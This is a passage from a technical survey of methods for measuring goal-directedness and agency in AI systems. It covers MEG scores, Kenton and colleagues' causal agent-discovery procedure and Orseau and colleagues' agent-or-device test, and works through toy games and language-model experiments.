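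MacDermott and colleagues have a more basic reason for not scoring a language model on its own text. For any deterministic policy, some utility function rewards whatever the policy does. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt, as most do when they pick the most likely token each time, would therefore get the highest possible score, whether the answer is a proof or one word repeated forty times. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the game, and they note that one could also penalise complicated utility functions.

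For a language model, the decision should be the action that the scaffold parses from the model's text, and the target should be something that happens in the game. The model then has the same short list of options as the game program.

### Estimating the language model's policy

A model that reasons before it answers makes most of its choices in the reasoning. Its probability of taking action a in state s is

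π(a | s) = Σ_r P(r | s) · P(a | r, s),

where r ranges over the reasoning texts it might write. Once the model has written "so I should go left", the probability of the token for "left" is close to 1, and nearly all the uncertainty lies in which reasoning text it happened to produce. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, met this problem with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that they asked to walk through grids. They ran the model ten times on each grid and used the frequency of its actions instead of the token probabilities. An analyst who relied on the token probability from a single run of the two-square task would see a model that appears certain of its move and would give it 0.69 nats, although over many runs it reaches the goal only 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

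MEG needs fewer repeated runs than some other statistics. Estimating a policy's entropy in a given state requires several observations of the system in that state, because a state that only one run reaches will look perfectly predictable. For MEG, the analyst needs only the log-probability that the soft-optimal policy gives each recorded move, and can pool moves from all states. Small samples still inflate the result by roughly 1/(2n) nats per move for n independent moves, which is 0.05 for ten moves and 0.005 for a hundred. When the utility function is unknown, the analyst also has to fit its parameters, and the inflation grows with the number of parameters.

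Temperature is a setting that sharpens the token probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Suppose the language model in the two-square task answers without reasoning, in one token, and has the right token at 0.8 when the temperature is 1. Its scores would be:

| Temperature | Probability of reaching the goal | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
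| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The network is the same in every row, so each score applies to the model at a particular temperature. When the model reasons before acting, temperature affects every reasoning token, and its effect on the final action is hard to predict. Other settings, such as reasoning effort, also matter. Arghal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and the "low" reasoning setting, because on large or crowded grids the model would not finish reasoning even with 10,000 tokens.

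Repeated runs can show large differences between models in the same game. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play a lopsided matching pennies game at a temperature of 1. With reasoning, and as the second player, Gemma 4 chose "left" in about 15% of its replies, Qwen3.8 in about 2%, and Gemini in none. Gemini's goal-directedness can't be inferred from this consistency alone, because its score with respect to its pay-off would be 0.69 nats against an opponent who makes "left" the worse choice and zero against an equilibrium opponent.

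### Answers that are not legal moves

When a language model names an illegal move or gives no answer, the experimenter has to decide what to record. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an error of this kind in the first release of their study. A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply had led some models to return empty answers, which the parser silently replaced with fixed actions. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from the parser. The error invalidated the whole profile of one model, Kimi K2.

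The effect on MEG can be large. Take again the model that always finds the goal when it answers, but gives no usable answer in 40% of rounds. The same transcripts produce these scores:

| Treatment of unusable answers | Score (nats per round) |
|---|---|
| Leave those rounds out | 0.69 |
| Play a random move | 0.19 |
| Always play "left" | 0.19 |
| Count "no answer" as a third option that pays nothing | 0.15 |

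The fixed move makes the model look like the lopsided player described earlier, whose score rises to 0.36 when the target includes the goal's side. Here the parser causes the entire rise. Adding a third option would also raise the search player's score, from 0.69 to 1.10 nats, because the player would be credited with avoiding an answer that its builders had made impossible.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded the invalid moves from their corrected analysis. This is right when the experimenter's token limit caused the invalid move. It is less suitable when the model had room to answer, because a model that fails mostly on hard positions would then be scored mainly on easy ones. In that case it seems better to count an invalid move as one of the model's options and report how often it occurred.

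### The goal in the prompt

The rules of the game fix a game program's goal, but a prompt can change a language model's goal from one round to the next, so the target variables have to include the instruction.

For example, suppose that the prompt in the two-square task contains the instruction "go to the goal" in half of the rounds and "avoid the goal" in the other half. An obedient model follows the instruction 80% of the time, and a stubborn one goes to the goal 80% of the time regardless. If the pay-off is the only target, the obedient model scores zero, because it reaches the goal in half of the rounds, and the stubborn model scores 0.19. If the target includes the instruction and the utility function is unknown, both models score 0.19, since some utility function fits each of them. To tell them apart, the analyst has to specify a utility function that assigns 1 to following the instruction.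 The obedient model then scores 0.19 and the stubborn one zero. An experiment that never varies the instruction cannot distinguish the two models.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's behavior even when the pay-offs stay the same. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, a change of framing raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 0.08 to between 0.65 and 0.67, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. A score from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's score under another.

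### Units and the highest possible score

The highest possible score for one decision is ln 4 = 1.39 nats on a grid with four moves and ln 35 = 3.56 nats in a chess position with 35 legal moves. The maximum is 13.9 nats over a ten-step walk and 142 nats over 40 chess moves from such positions, so a chess player can score ten times as much as a grid walker only because its game is longer and has more options.

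One remedy is to divide the score by this maximum, or ceiling. The table shows the result for a player that finds the single best move 80% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the other moves, which are equally bad. It also shows the result for a perfect player in a position where several moves tie for best.

| Decision | Ceiling (nats) | Finds the only best move 80% of the time | Perfect player with tied best moves |
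|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 0.69 | 0.19 (28%) | – |
| Grid with four moves | 1.39 | 0.67 (48%) | 0.69 (50%), two tied |
| Chess with 35 moves | 3.56 | 2.35 (66%) | 1.95 (55%), five tied |

Dividing by the ceiling doesn't make scores from different games comparable. The same 80% success rate gives 28%, 48% or 66% of the ceiling, depending on the number of options. This is reasonable if the score is meant as evidence, since a player is much less likely to find one move in 35 by luck than one in two. Ties are a more serious problem. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are equally good, so a perfect player gets only half of the ceiling. In the chess example, a player that finds the best move 80% of the time in a position with one good move gets a higher share of the ceiling than a perfect player in a position with five equally good moves.

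The CliffWorld results show the same thing. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats per episode with one goal square and 16.8 with three. If each step offers four moves, an episode must have at least 28 steps, because 27 steps allow at most 37.4 nats. The maximum is then at least 38.8 nats, so the optimal policy with three goal squares scores at most 43% of it.

Dividing instead by an optimal player's score would give perfect play a score of 1 even when moves tie. But the analyst must solve the game first, and the ratio becomes unstable when most moves are good. If 34 of 35 moves are equally good, an optimal player scores only 0.03 nats, less than the upward error from fitting β to ten moves. If all moves are equally good, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

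No divisor of this kind accounts for the player's ability. Everitt and colleagues have a point about this when they criticize measures like MEG for equating goal-directedness with task performance. Their criticism is not quite accurate, though, since a perfect player scores low in an easy game and a player that always loses on purpose can score high. Suppose one language model misreads the board in 40% of rounds and guesses, while another reads it perfectly but chooses at random in 40% of rounds. Both reach the goal 80% of the time, and both score 0.19.

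### Published scores

There appear to be no published MEG scores for a deep game-playing agent or a language model. "Measuring Goal-Directedness", the December 2024 paper that introduced MEG, contains only the small grid experiments. It suggests as future work applying MEG to a network's hidden states, by scoring an agent against utility functions that take those states as input.

The closest published figure for language models is the λ that Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted to their models' choices. They use *quantal response equilibrium*, a game-theory model in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ · U), where U is the action's expected pay-off given how the others play. For a single decision, λ equals β. Doubling the pay-offs halves λ for the same choices, and λ reflects both the model's preferences and its sampling temperature. MEG also depends on the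 temperature, but not on the pay-off units.

Their utility function and opponent model are also problematic. In the bluffing game, they assume that the player's estimate of how often the opponent will challenge a claim starts at 0.4 and changes by a fixed rule. The utility function comes from the first release of the study and doesn't match the pay-offs the models were playing for. They therefore treat λ as a summary of the data, not a measure of rationality. They also found that each model's own average bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium or λ-based model they tried. This matters for MEG too, because it compares the goal hypothesis only with random choice, and a habit can also predict choices much better than random choice does.

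Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but report accuracy, entropy and distance from the optimal policy instead. Their experiment would be well suited to computing it. They ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each of 300 grids and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, which an analyst can express as a utility of −1 per step. The largest grids have 225 squares, so soft value iteration would be easy, and a search program could play the same grids with the same four moves.

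## Finding agents by changing the consequences of their actions

MEG uses only a system's behaviour in the environment where the analyst watched it, so a habit that happens to suit that environment can score as high as real pursuit of a goal. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by how it would respond if its actions had different consequences, so they change those consequences and check whether the policy changes too. From this definition they derive a procedure that uses experiments on a set of variables to label each one as a decision, a utility or a chance event. The analyst doesn't have to guess which variables are decisions, as they do with MEG.

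### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the ground is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse cannot see it. Its utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

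pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

The best choice changes with p and q:

| p (position matches choice) | q (cheese on the right) | Choosing right pays | Choosing left pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A mouse that knows p and q and wants the cheese will change its choice when either number crosses one half. As the last row shows, an experimenter who only moved q from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the cheese.

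Kenton and colleagues record these dependencies by giving each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines it. The mechanism of X is the slip probability, the mechanism of U is the cheese probability, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D means that moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule. Researchers who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in every country. Agents violate this assumption, so the procedure searches for violations.

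To make the idea of changing a mechanism concrete, suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from past ones. The experimenter makes the same change to the mechanism in every round, gives the mouse time to learn, and then works out the mouse's new rule from many further rounds. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects a single round after the learning has finished, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

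### From experiments to labels

The procedure, called leave-one-out discovery, tests every ordered pair of variables. For the pair W and V, the experimenter sets all the other variables to fixed values, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does under at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. The mouse example has six variables, counting the three mechanisms, so it has 30 ordered pairs.

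The slip probability and the cheese probability both affect the mouse's decision rule, but the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about the ice only because it affects the chance of getting the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues mark some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if V's rule still responds to changes in W's rule when the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else, but no longer responds when the experimenter stops V from affecting anything else.

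If the experimenter hands out the cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, so the arrow from the slip probability is not terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut off in this model, so the mouse still responds to the cheese probability. If the ice carries the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese probability. Because of these two results, the arrow from the cheese probability is terminal.

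A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance events. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance event, as intended.

### The assumptions behind the correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, in every situation it might face. When there are several agents, each must play a best response to the others from every point in the game onwards. A chess program, for example, would have to play perfectly after any change to the rules. The language model in the two-square task violates this assumption even without an intervention,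 because it misses the goal in one round out of five.

Agents must also break ties between equally good rules in a fixed way, so that they don't switch between them arbitrarily. Only decisions may have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to install any deterministic rule for any variable, and the agents must be able to learn of it. Finally, the decisions and utilities of different agents must form separate groups, with each agent's decisions affecting its own utility. Kenton and colleagues show that if a human and a robot assistant share one utility, which violates this last assumption, the procedure merges them into a single agent. It would presumably do the same to two language models playing as partners in a cooperative game.

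The assumption of optimal response matters because the procedure draws an arrow whenever a policy changes, even if the new policy is no better. Suppose a message about a rule change merely confuses a language model, which then reaches the goal in 50% of rounds instead of 80%. The procedure still draws an arrow because the policy has changed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can produce false positives when their stronger assumptions don't hold. An experimenter working with imperfect players should therefore also check that the new policy does better under the new rules than the old policy would have.

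### Frozen policies and the processes that train them

Thermostats and frozen learned policies generally fail Kenton and colleagues' test, but they pass when the process that designed or trained them is counted as part of the system. This is because a change in the rules can't alter a policy that is already fixed, while it can alter what a designer builds or what training produces. The distinction between interventions made before players choose their policies and those made afterwards comes from game theory. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that created it.

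AlphaZero fits this description well. The same training algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, and produced a different policy for each set of rules.

Including the training process makes less difference for a language model. Reversing the controls of the two-square task before training would not change the model's final weights, because the task played no part in its training. If a task was invented after training, the model can learn about a change to it only from its prompt or from its experience during the task.

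### The two-square task with the controls reversed

Applying the test to the two-square task requires one more variable, X, the square where the system ends up. Normally, the left button leads to the left square and the right button to the right square. The experimenter then swaps what the buttons do. A system that acts to get the pay-off and has information about the swap should press the button on the opposite side from the goal.

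Suppose that a frozen network learned to reach the goal every time under the normal controls. The search player learns about the swap when somebody corrects its simulator, and the language model when a sentence in its prompt mentions it. After reading this sentence, the language model presses the correct button with probability 0.7 (another invented number). The chances of reaching the goal are then:

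| System | Normal controls | Reversed, not informed | Reversed, informed | Reversed since before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Search player | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Language model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The frozen network has no input that could inform it of the change, so it fails the test unless the test includes its training. The search player and the language model both change which button they press without being told which one to press, and both do better than they would have with their old policies.

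### Whether a prompt is an input or a mechanism

Whether the language model passes the test depends on how the policy is defined. If the policy is the function from prompts to actions, it is fixed by the weights, and the sentence about the controls is just another observation, like the side the goal is on. The model then fails the test. The search player fails for the same reason, since its program is fixed and reads the simulator as data. If the policy is instead the map from the goal's side to a button, the prompt changes the language model's policy, the simulator changes the search player's, and both systems pass.

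Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. They give the example of a thermometer blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. If the modeller includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out correctness makes the thermometer the utility.

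The objection would also disqualify humans, the clearest example of agents, because they too learn about such changes through their senses. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents partly because one can tell them in words that their actions now have different consequences. But a person who hears that the controls are reversed is receiving an observation, and one could describe their brain at that moment as a fixed function of everything it has taken in.

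Not every useful input shows that the system itself adapts. If somebody replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler and flips its switch from heating to cooling, the thermostat behaves correctly, but the person did the adapting. The prompt and the simulator are different because they describe the consequences of actions and leave the system to work out what to do. A prompt that told the model to press left when the goal is on the right would be more like the switch. An experimenter can tell the two apart by testing changes that nobody prepared the system for, such as a third square or a button that works only half the time. The switch's two positions cannot represent such changes, but a simulator can contain any rules that someone can program.

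In a stricter check, suggested by the rule for terminal arrows, the experimenter tells the model that the buttons are disconnected and then varies which square gives the reward. An agent that acts for the sake of consequences should not respond to the change, since its choice no longer affects the outcome. If the model keeps pressing the button on the side with the reward, the procedure removes the terminal arrow and no longer labels the model's move as a decision. This seems too strict, because a person might do the same out of habit, since they would lose nothing by it.

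The experimenter could also use the prompt or the simulator to falsely indicate that the controls are reversed. Both systems would then move away from the goal, while a mouse that learns from repeated rounds would soon notice the mistake. The test on informed systems therefore shows that they act on a description of the consequences, but not that they would discover a change by themselves.

On balance, it seems right to count both the search player and the language model as agents in this task, provided that the information describes the rules and doesn't dictate the action. But the label gives little information about how many changes each system could handle or how well. Experiments with altered games give more.

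### Game agents under changed rules

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained AI players on altered versions of their Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stopped moving. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stayed still while the ball travelled towards the player. The players had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and chose moves with a neural network or a decision tree, without search.

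Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across the full set of variations. IMPALA, one of the strongest, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to humans. The humans, who had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes, improved in 13 of the 15. Pong is an example of why a network can fail in an easier game. The opponent normally moves up and down with the ball, and the network had learned to use the opponent's position to find the ball.

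In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the researchers changed the rules after the policies were fixed, and nothing informed the networks of the change. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the training process, which might have learned the altered games easily. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game. Still, a network that had learned to follow the ball wouldn't have needed to adapt when the opponent stopped moving, so the results show that the networks relied on accidental regularities.

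*HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same set of altered games, includes an option to change the reward. This corresponds to changing the mechanism of the utility, but a frozen network that doesn't receive the reward as input while playing can't respond to the change.

A search program has an advantage here because it chooses its moves at decision time, using a model that someone can correct. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) makes this argument for planning methods in general and warns that a learned policy can become outdated when the environment changes. AlphaZero combines a planner with a learned network, so its network may still be outdated after someone corrects its simulator.

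Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, investigated this problem. At each step, AlphaZero's search explores the move with the highest value of

Q + C · π · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, π is the network's prior for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and C is a constant that controls exploration. In the two-square task with reversed controls, suppose the network still gives a prior of 0.95 to the old button and 0.05 to the correct one. Let C be 1 and let an untried move have Q = 0. The search tries the old button 18 or 19 times before it tries the correct one for the first time. It then finds a value of 1, keeps exploring that button, and prefers it after about 40 simulations in total. A search player with 800 simulations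 therefore adapts, but one with 20 does not, although both have the correct simulator.

Longer games are harder because the search usually stops before the end of the game and relies on the network's value estimates. Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero to cross an 8 by 8 maze with two walls, each with one hole, and then moved the holes. When the two holes swapped sides, standard AlphaZero failed, even with a relatively large number of simulations. The network still gave a high value to squares near the old hole. The only penalty for bumping into a wall was a 5% discount for the lost step, so a simulated path from a square with an estimated value of 0.9 would need 12 bumps in a row before its value fell below 0.5.

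The modified search solved both swapped mazes with few simulations. It uses C = 0 to search more deeply along promising paths, keeps the relevant part of the search tree from one move to the next, and blocks paths that return to a square they have already visited. Without this blocking, performance was close to zero at every number of simulations tested, and even a search tree of 512 nodes did not find a way around the wall. Both versions used the same network and simulator, so whether a search player is judged to be an agent can depend on details of the search. The tests used small single-player mazes, and the methods may work differently in larger games.

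### Language models under changed rules

The early study *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models such as GPT-4 on familiar tasks and on versions with altered assumptions. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, though usually still better than chance. The models usually understood the altered assumptions when the researchers checked. This check matters for the agency test because a system can't be expected to adapt to a change it doesn't know about. The models tested are now several generations old.

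In games as well, a model can understand a rule without being able to use it. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tested six language models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing blocks of text. GPT-4o did best, while smaller models struggled to recognise how the game worked or to apply rule changes. Further training on game data improved two models' analysis of the levels but did not significantly improve their solutions.

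More recent experiments make models discover the rules themselves. In *SciGame* (2026), models infer scientific laws, some real and some altered, from observations. When models received four preset observations, they succeeded on 58.6% of the real laws in the "historical" set of tasks and 21.3% of those in the "temporal" set. On altered laws, no model succeeded in the historical set, and the average was 8.9% in the temporal set. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own observations, its success rate on altered laws in the temporal set rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

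The researchers suggest that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered laws. But their results also indicate that four observations were too few to identify them, and a model may partly remember the real laws. The drop from 58.6% to zero therefore doesn't measure adaptation alone. GPT-6 Astra did better when it could run its own experiments, which shows that the way a model is informed matters.

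*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is closer to the case of the mouse that learns over many rounds. It uses new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. One of them brings a player closer to promotion for taking a co-worker's lunch, but not for diligence. Language-model agents could learn the rules from experience but struggled to turn them into good strategies, and the best human players beat the best agent.

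An agent should also keep its policy when only the description of a game changes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested this by rewording tic-tac-toe without changing its possible positions and outcomes. One version replaced X and O with B and W, and another retold the rules as a story. The models played largely the same way, apart from some declines that followed no general pattern. They often recognised the game, so they may still have relied on remembered positions. But the result suggests that unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the poor performance on altered rules.

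### What adaptation implies about world models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes in the environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's policies under the different changes.

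In the example of the mouse on the ice, suppose that, with probability m, the experimenter replaces the usual set-up with one in which choosing left always gives a reward of 1 and choosing right gives nothing, and that the mouse knows m. The expected reward is then 0.7(1 − m) for choosing right and 0.3(1 − m) + m for choosing left. An optimal mouse switches from right to left at m = 2/7, where these are equal. An experimenter who observes this switch can calculate that choosing right originally had an expected reward of 0.7. If the experimenter also knows that q = 0.9, they can calculate that p = 0.75, and so how slippery the ice is.

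If the mouse is only guaranteed to get within 0.05 of the best pay-off, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.25 and m = 0.32. The experimenter's estimate of p could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.80, so the experimenter can recover only an approximate model from an imperfect agent.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also distinguishes this kind of theorem from older results in decision theory, which show that one can describe a rational agent as if it had beliefs and a utility function. One may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that chooses at random, but this doesn't mean the policy required a world model. The evidence that an agent requires one is that it does well under many conditions.

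By these theorems, a system that responded optimally to every change in the rules would need an exact causal model, so the optimal-response assumption is a strong one. Most of the search player's causal model is in its simulator, which its builders supply and correct. A language model has to learn its causal model in training or build one from its prompt as it reasons. Poor results on altered rules don't show that a language model has no causal model. The theorems don't apply to systems that adapt badly, and such a system may have a causal model that covers only familiar cases.

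### Objections and replies

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables is arbitrary. In their own example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, and they draw two diagrams of this situation with the same causal structure. The procedure finds an agent when they label the cheese's position and the mouse's response as mechanisms, but not when they treat them as ordinary variables.

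Distinguishing changes within a round from changes across rounds partly answers this. In the two-square task, the goal's side varies from round to round and the system sees it each time, while the controls stay the same until the experimenter changes them. Labelling the goal's side a mechanism would make the frozen network count as an agent merely for responding to it. The choice of label determines which changes a system has to cope with to count as an agent, and a modeller can justify the choice on those grounds. This answer is weaker if the controls can change every round and the prompt reports their current state.

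MacDermott and colleagues also point out that Kenton and colleagues' procedure is designed for models that include the agent's utility as a variable, whereas MEG adds a utility as a hypothesis. If the true utility is missing, the procedure instead labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities. This is often a reasonable description of what the system is pursuing, but the result then depends on which variables the modeller included.

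Their objection that the procedure is impractical is hard to dispute for the full version. With X added, the two-square task has eight variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 56 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other six variables. If the system includes its training process, every change of rules requires another training run. Kenton and colleagues describe the process as possible in principle and note that more efficient methods of causal discovery exist. However, testing whether a policy responds to one particular change takes only two conditions, as in many of the experiments above. Small effects still take many trials to detect. For example, reliably distinguishing success rates of 80% and 70% takes about 300 rounds in each condition.

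MacDermott and colleagues prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer because agency seems to be a matter of degree. Their idea of computing MEG under interventions would combine the two approaches. In the two-square task, this could mean reversing the controls in half of the rounds and telling the systems each time which controls apply. The search player reaches the goal in every round and scores 0.69 nats. The language model reaches it in 75% of rounds and scores 0.13. The frozen network, which scored 0.69 under normal controls, reaches it in half of the rounds and scores zero.

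This gives a graded version of the test, but the score depends on how often each condition occurs. If the controls are reversed in only one round out of ten, the frozen network reaches the goal 90% of the time and scores 0.37, even though it does not respond to the reversal.

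## Tests of whether a goal explains behaviour better than a reflex

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal hypothesis with a reflex, a fixed rule that goes straight from what a system senses to what it does. MEG instead compares the goal hypothesis with random choice. The paper calls a system that follows a reflex a device and one that acts to achieve a goal an agent. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from a record of what the system did.

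Informal examples compare describing a system by its goal with describing it as a device that reacts to inputs. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, only reacts to the board when it plays without search, but its goal of winning at Go is much shorter to state than the long list of weights needed to describe it as a device.

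### The agent-or-device posterior

Orseau and colleagues give each description a prior probability of 1/2. The agent side is a weighted list of goals, and the device side is a weighted list of input-output rules. M_g is the weighted average of the probabilities that the goals give to the recorded actions, and M_d is the same average for the rules. The posterior, the probability after seeing the record, is

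P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To get a probability from a goal, the analyst works out the best actions in each situation and then allows for mistakes. The system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, choosing evenly within each group. The analyst doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If every situation has one best action and one other, a record of T moves, k of them best, has probability

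k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)!

Ten best moves out of ten give a probability of 1/11, and five out of ten give 1/2,772. Since ε, the chance of a wrong move, can be as high as 1, ten wrong moves out of ten also give 1/11. With two options, the test therefore scores avoiding a goal the same as pursuing it, as MEG does.

Any model that predicts actions from past observations and actions can serve as a device. With unlimited computation, the best choice would be the set of all computable rules, with a weight of 2^−ℓ for a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down. But one of these rules is "work out the best action for this goal and take it", so a device can imitate any agent by adding a fixed length of planning code. Penalising slow programs creates the opposite problem, because the agent side's planning goes unpenalised and almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering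 each goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ to compensate. How heavily to penalise planning seems to be a judgement call, and it matters most for systems that plan a lot, such as game programs.

### Paths among four balloons

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle has four possible goals, one for each balloon. Under the device explanation, each move depends only on the previous move and the kind of cell in front of the triangle. Four moves and six kinds of cell make 24 contexts, so there are about 10¹⁴ ways to assign a move to each. The experimenters chose the paths themselves, so the results show how the formula treats different kinds of path, not whether any particular program is an agent.

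The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each side assigns to the path, in nats. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.001 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | above 0.999 |
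| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.001 |
| Heads for magenta, then changes to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | above 0.999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behaviour because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would rarely get there. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the agent's figure is 92.14, far worse than the device's, and the path is classified as a device's. The result also depends on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues concede that one might describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, but this goal is not on their list.

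The random path is the most awkward case. A third hypothesis, that each of the 100 steps is a random choice among four equally likely moves, would have given a figure of 138.63, which is better than both descriptions. The probability of 0.92 for a device therefore means only that the device description fits less badly than the other one. MEG would score this system near zero.

### Why two squares are too few

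In the two-square task, a system can follow four fixed rules: go towards the goal, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. Each rule is the only optimal one for some simple goal: reaching the goal, avoiding it, ending on the left, or ending on the right. If an analyst includes all four rules as devices and all four goals for agents, with equal weights and the same noise, each possible record is as probable under the device hypothesis as under the agent hypothesis. The posterior probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at 1/2 however many rounds are observed.

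The formula that Orseau and colleagues used in the grid gives other numbers, because it lets a device have a separate error rate in each context. Take ten rounds with the goal on each side five times. The search player reaches it ten times, and the language model eight times (four on each side). A coin-tosser reaches it twice on the left and three times on the right. The probabilities of being an agent are:

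| Player | Only goal: reach the pay-off | All four goals |
|---|---|---|
| Search player | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Language model | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Always goes left | 0.01 | 0.62 |

With one goal on the list, the test correctly rejects the player that always goes left. With four, it rates that player as likely to be an agent as the search player, and it rates the coin-tosser above the language model. The search player's 0.77 is also weak evidence of a goal, because it arises from the device having two error rates to estimate from the record while the agent has only one. After 100 perfect rounds the probability reaches 0.96, but it would return to 1/2 if the device had a single error rate.

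Kenton and colleagues raise this objection more generally. They read the test as a claim that a goal compresses an agent's behaviour, and they point out that a policy for one binary choice is already too short to compress. The calculation supports them, but the objection weakens as the number of situations grows, because a table of reflexes needs an entry for each situation while one goal covers them all. The straight path to the magenta balloon, for example, was already more than 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device.

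### The rock in the pipe

Their second objection is that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may class a rock blocking a pipe as an agent. Suppose the analyst gives the rock two options at each step, staying or rolling away, and records it staying for ten steps. Staying is always best for the goal of stopping the water, so the agent side assigns the record a probability of 1/11. A device that ignores its surroundings also assigns it 1/11, so the posterior probability that the rock is an agent is 1/2. If the device instead has separate probabilities for high and low water pressure, with five steps of each, it assigns the record only 1/36. The probability that the rock is an agent then rises to 0.77, the same as for the search player.

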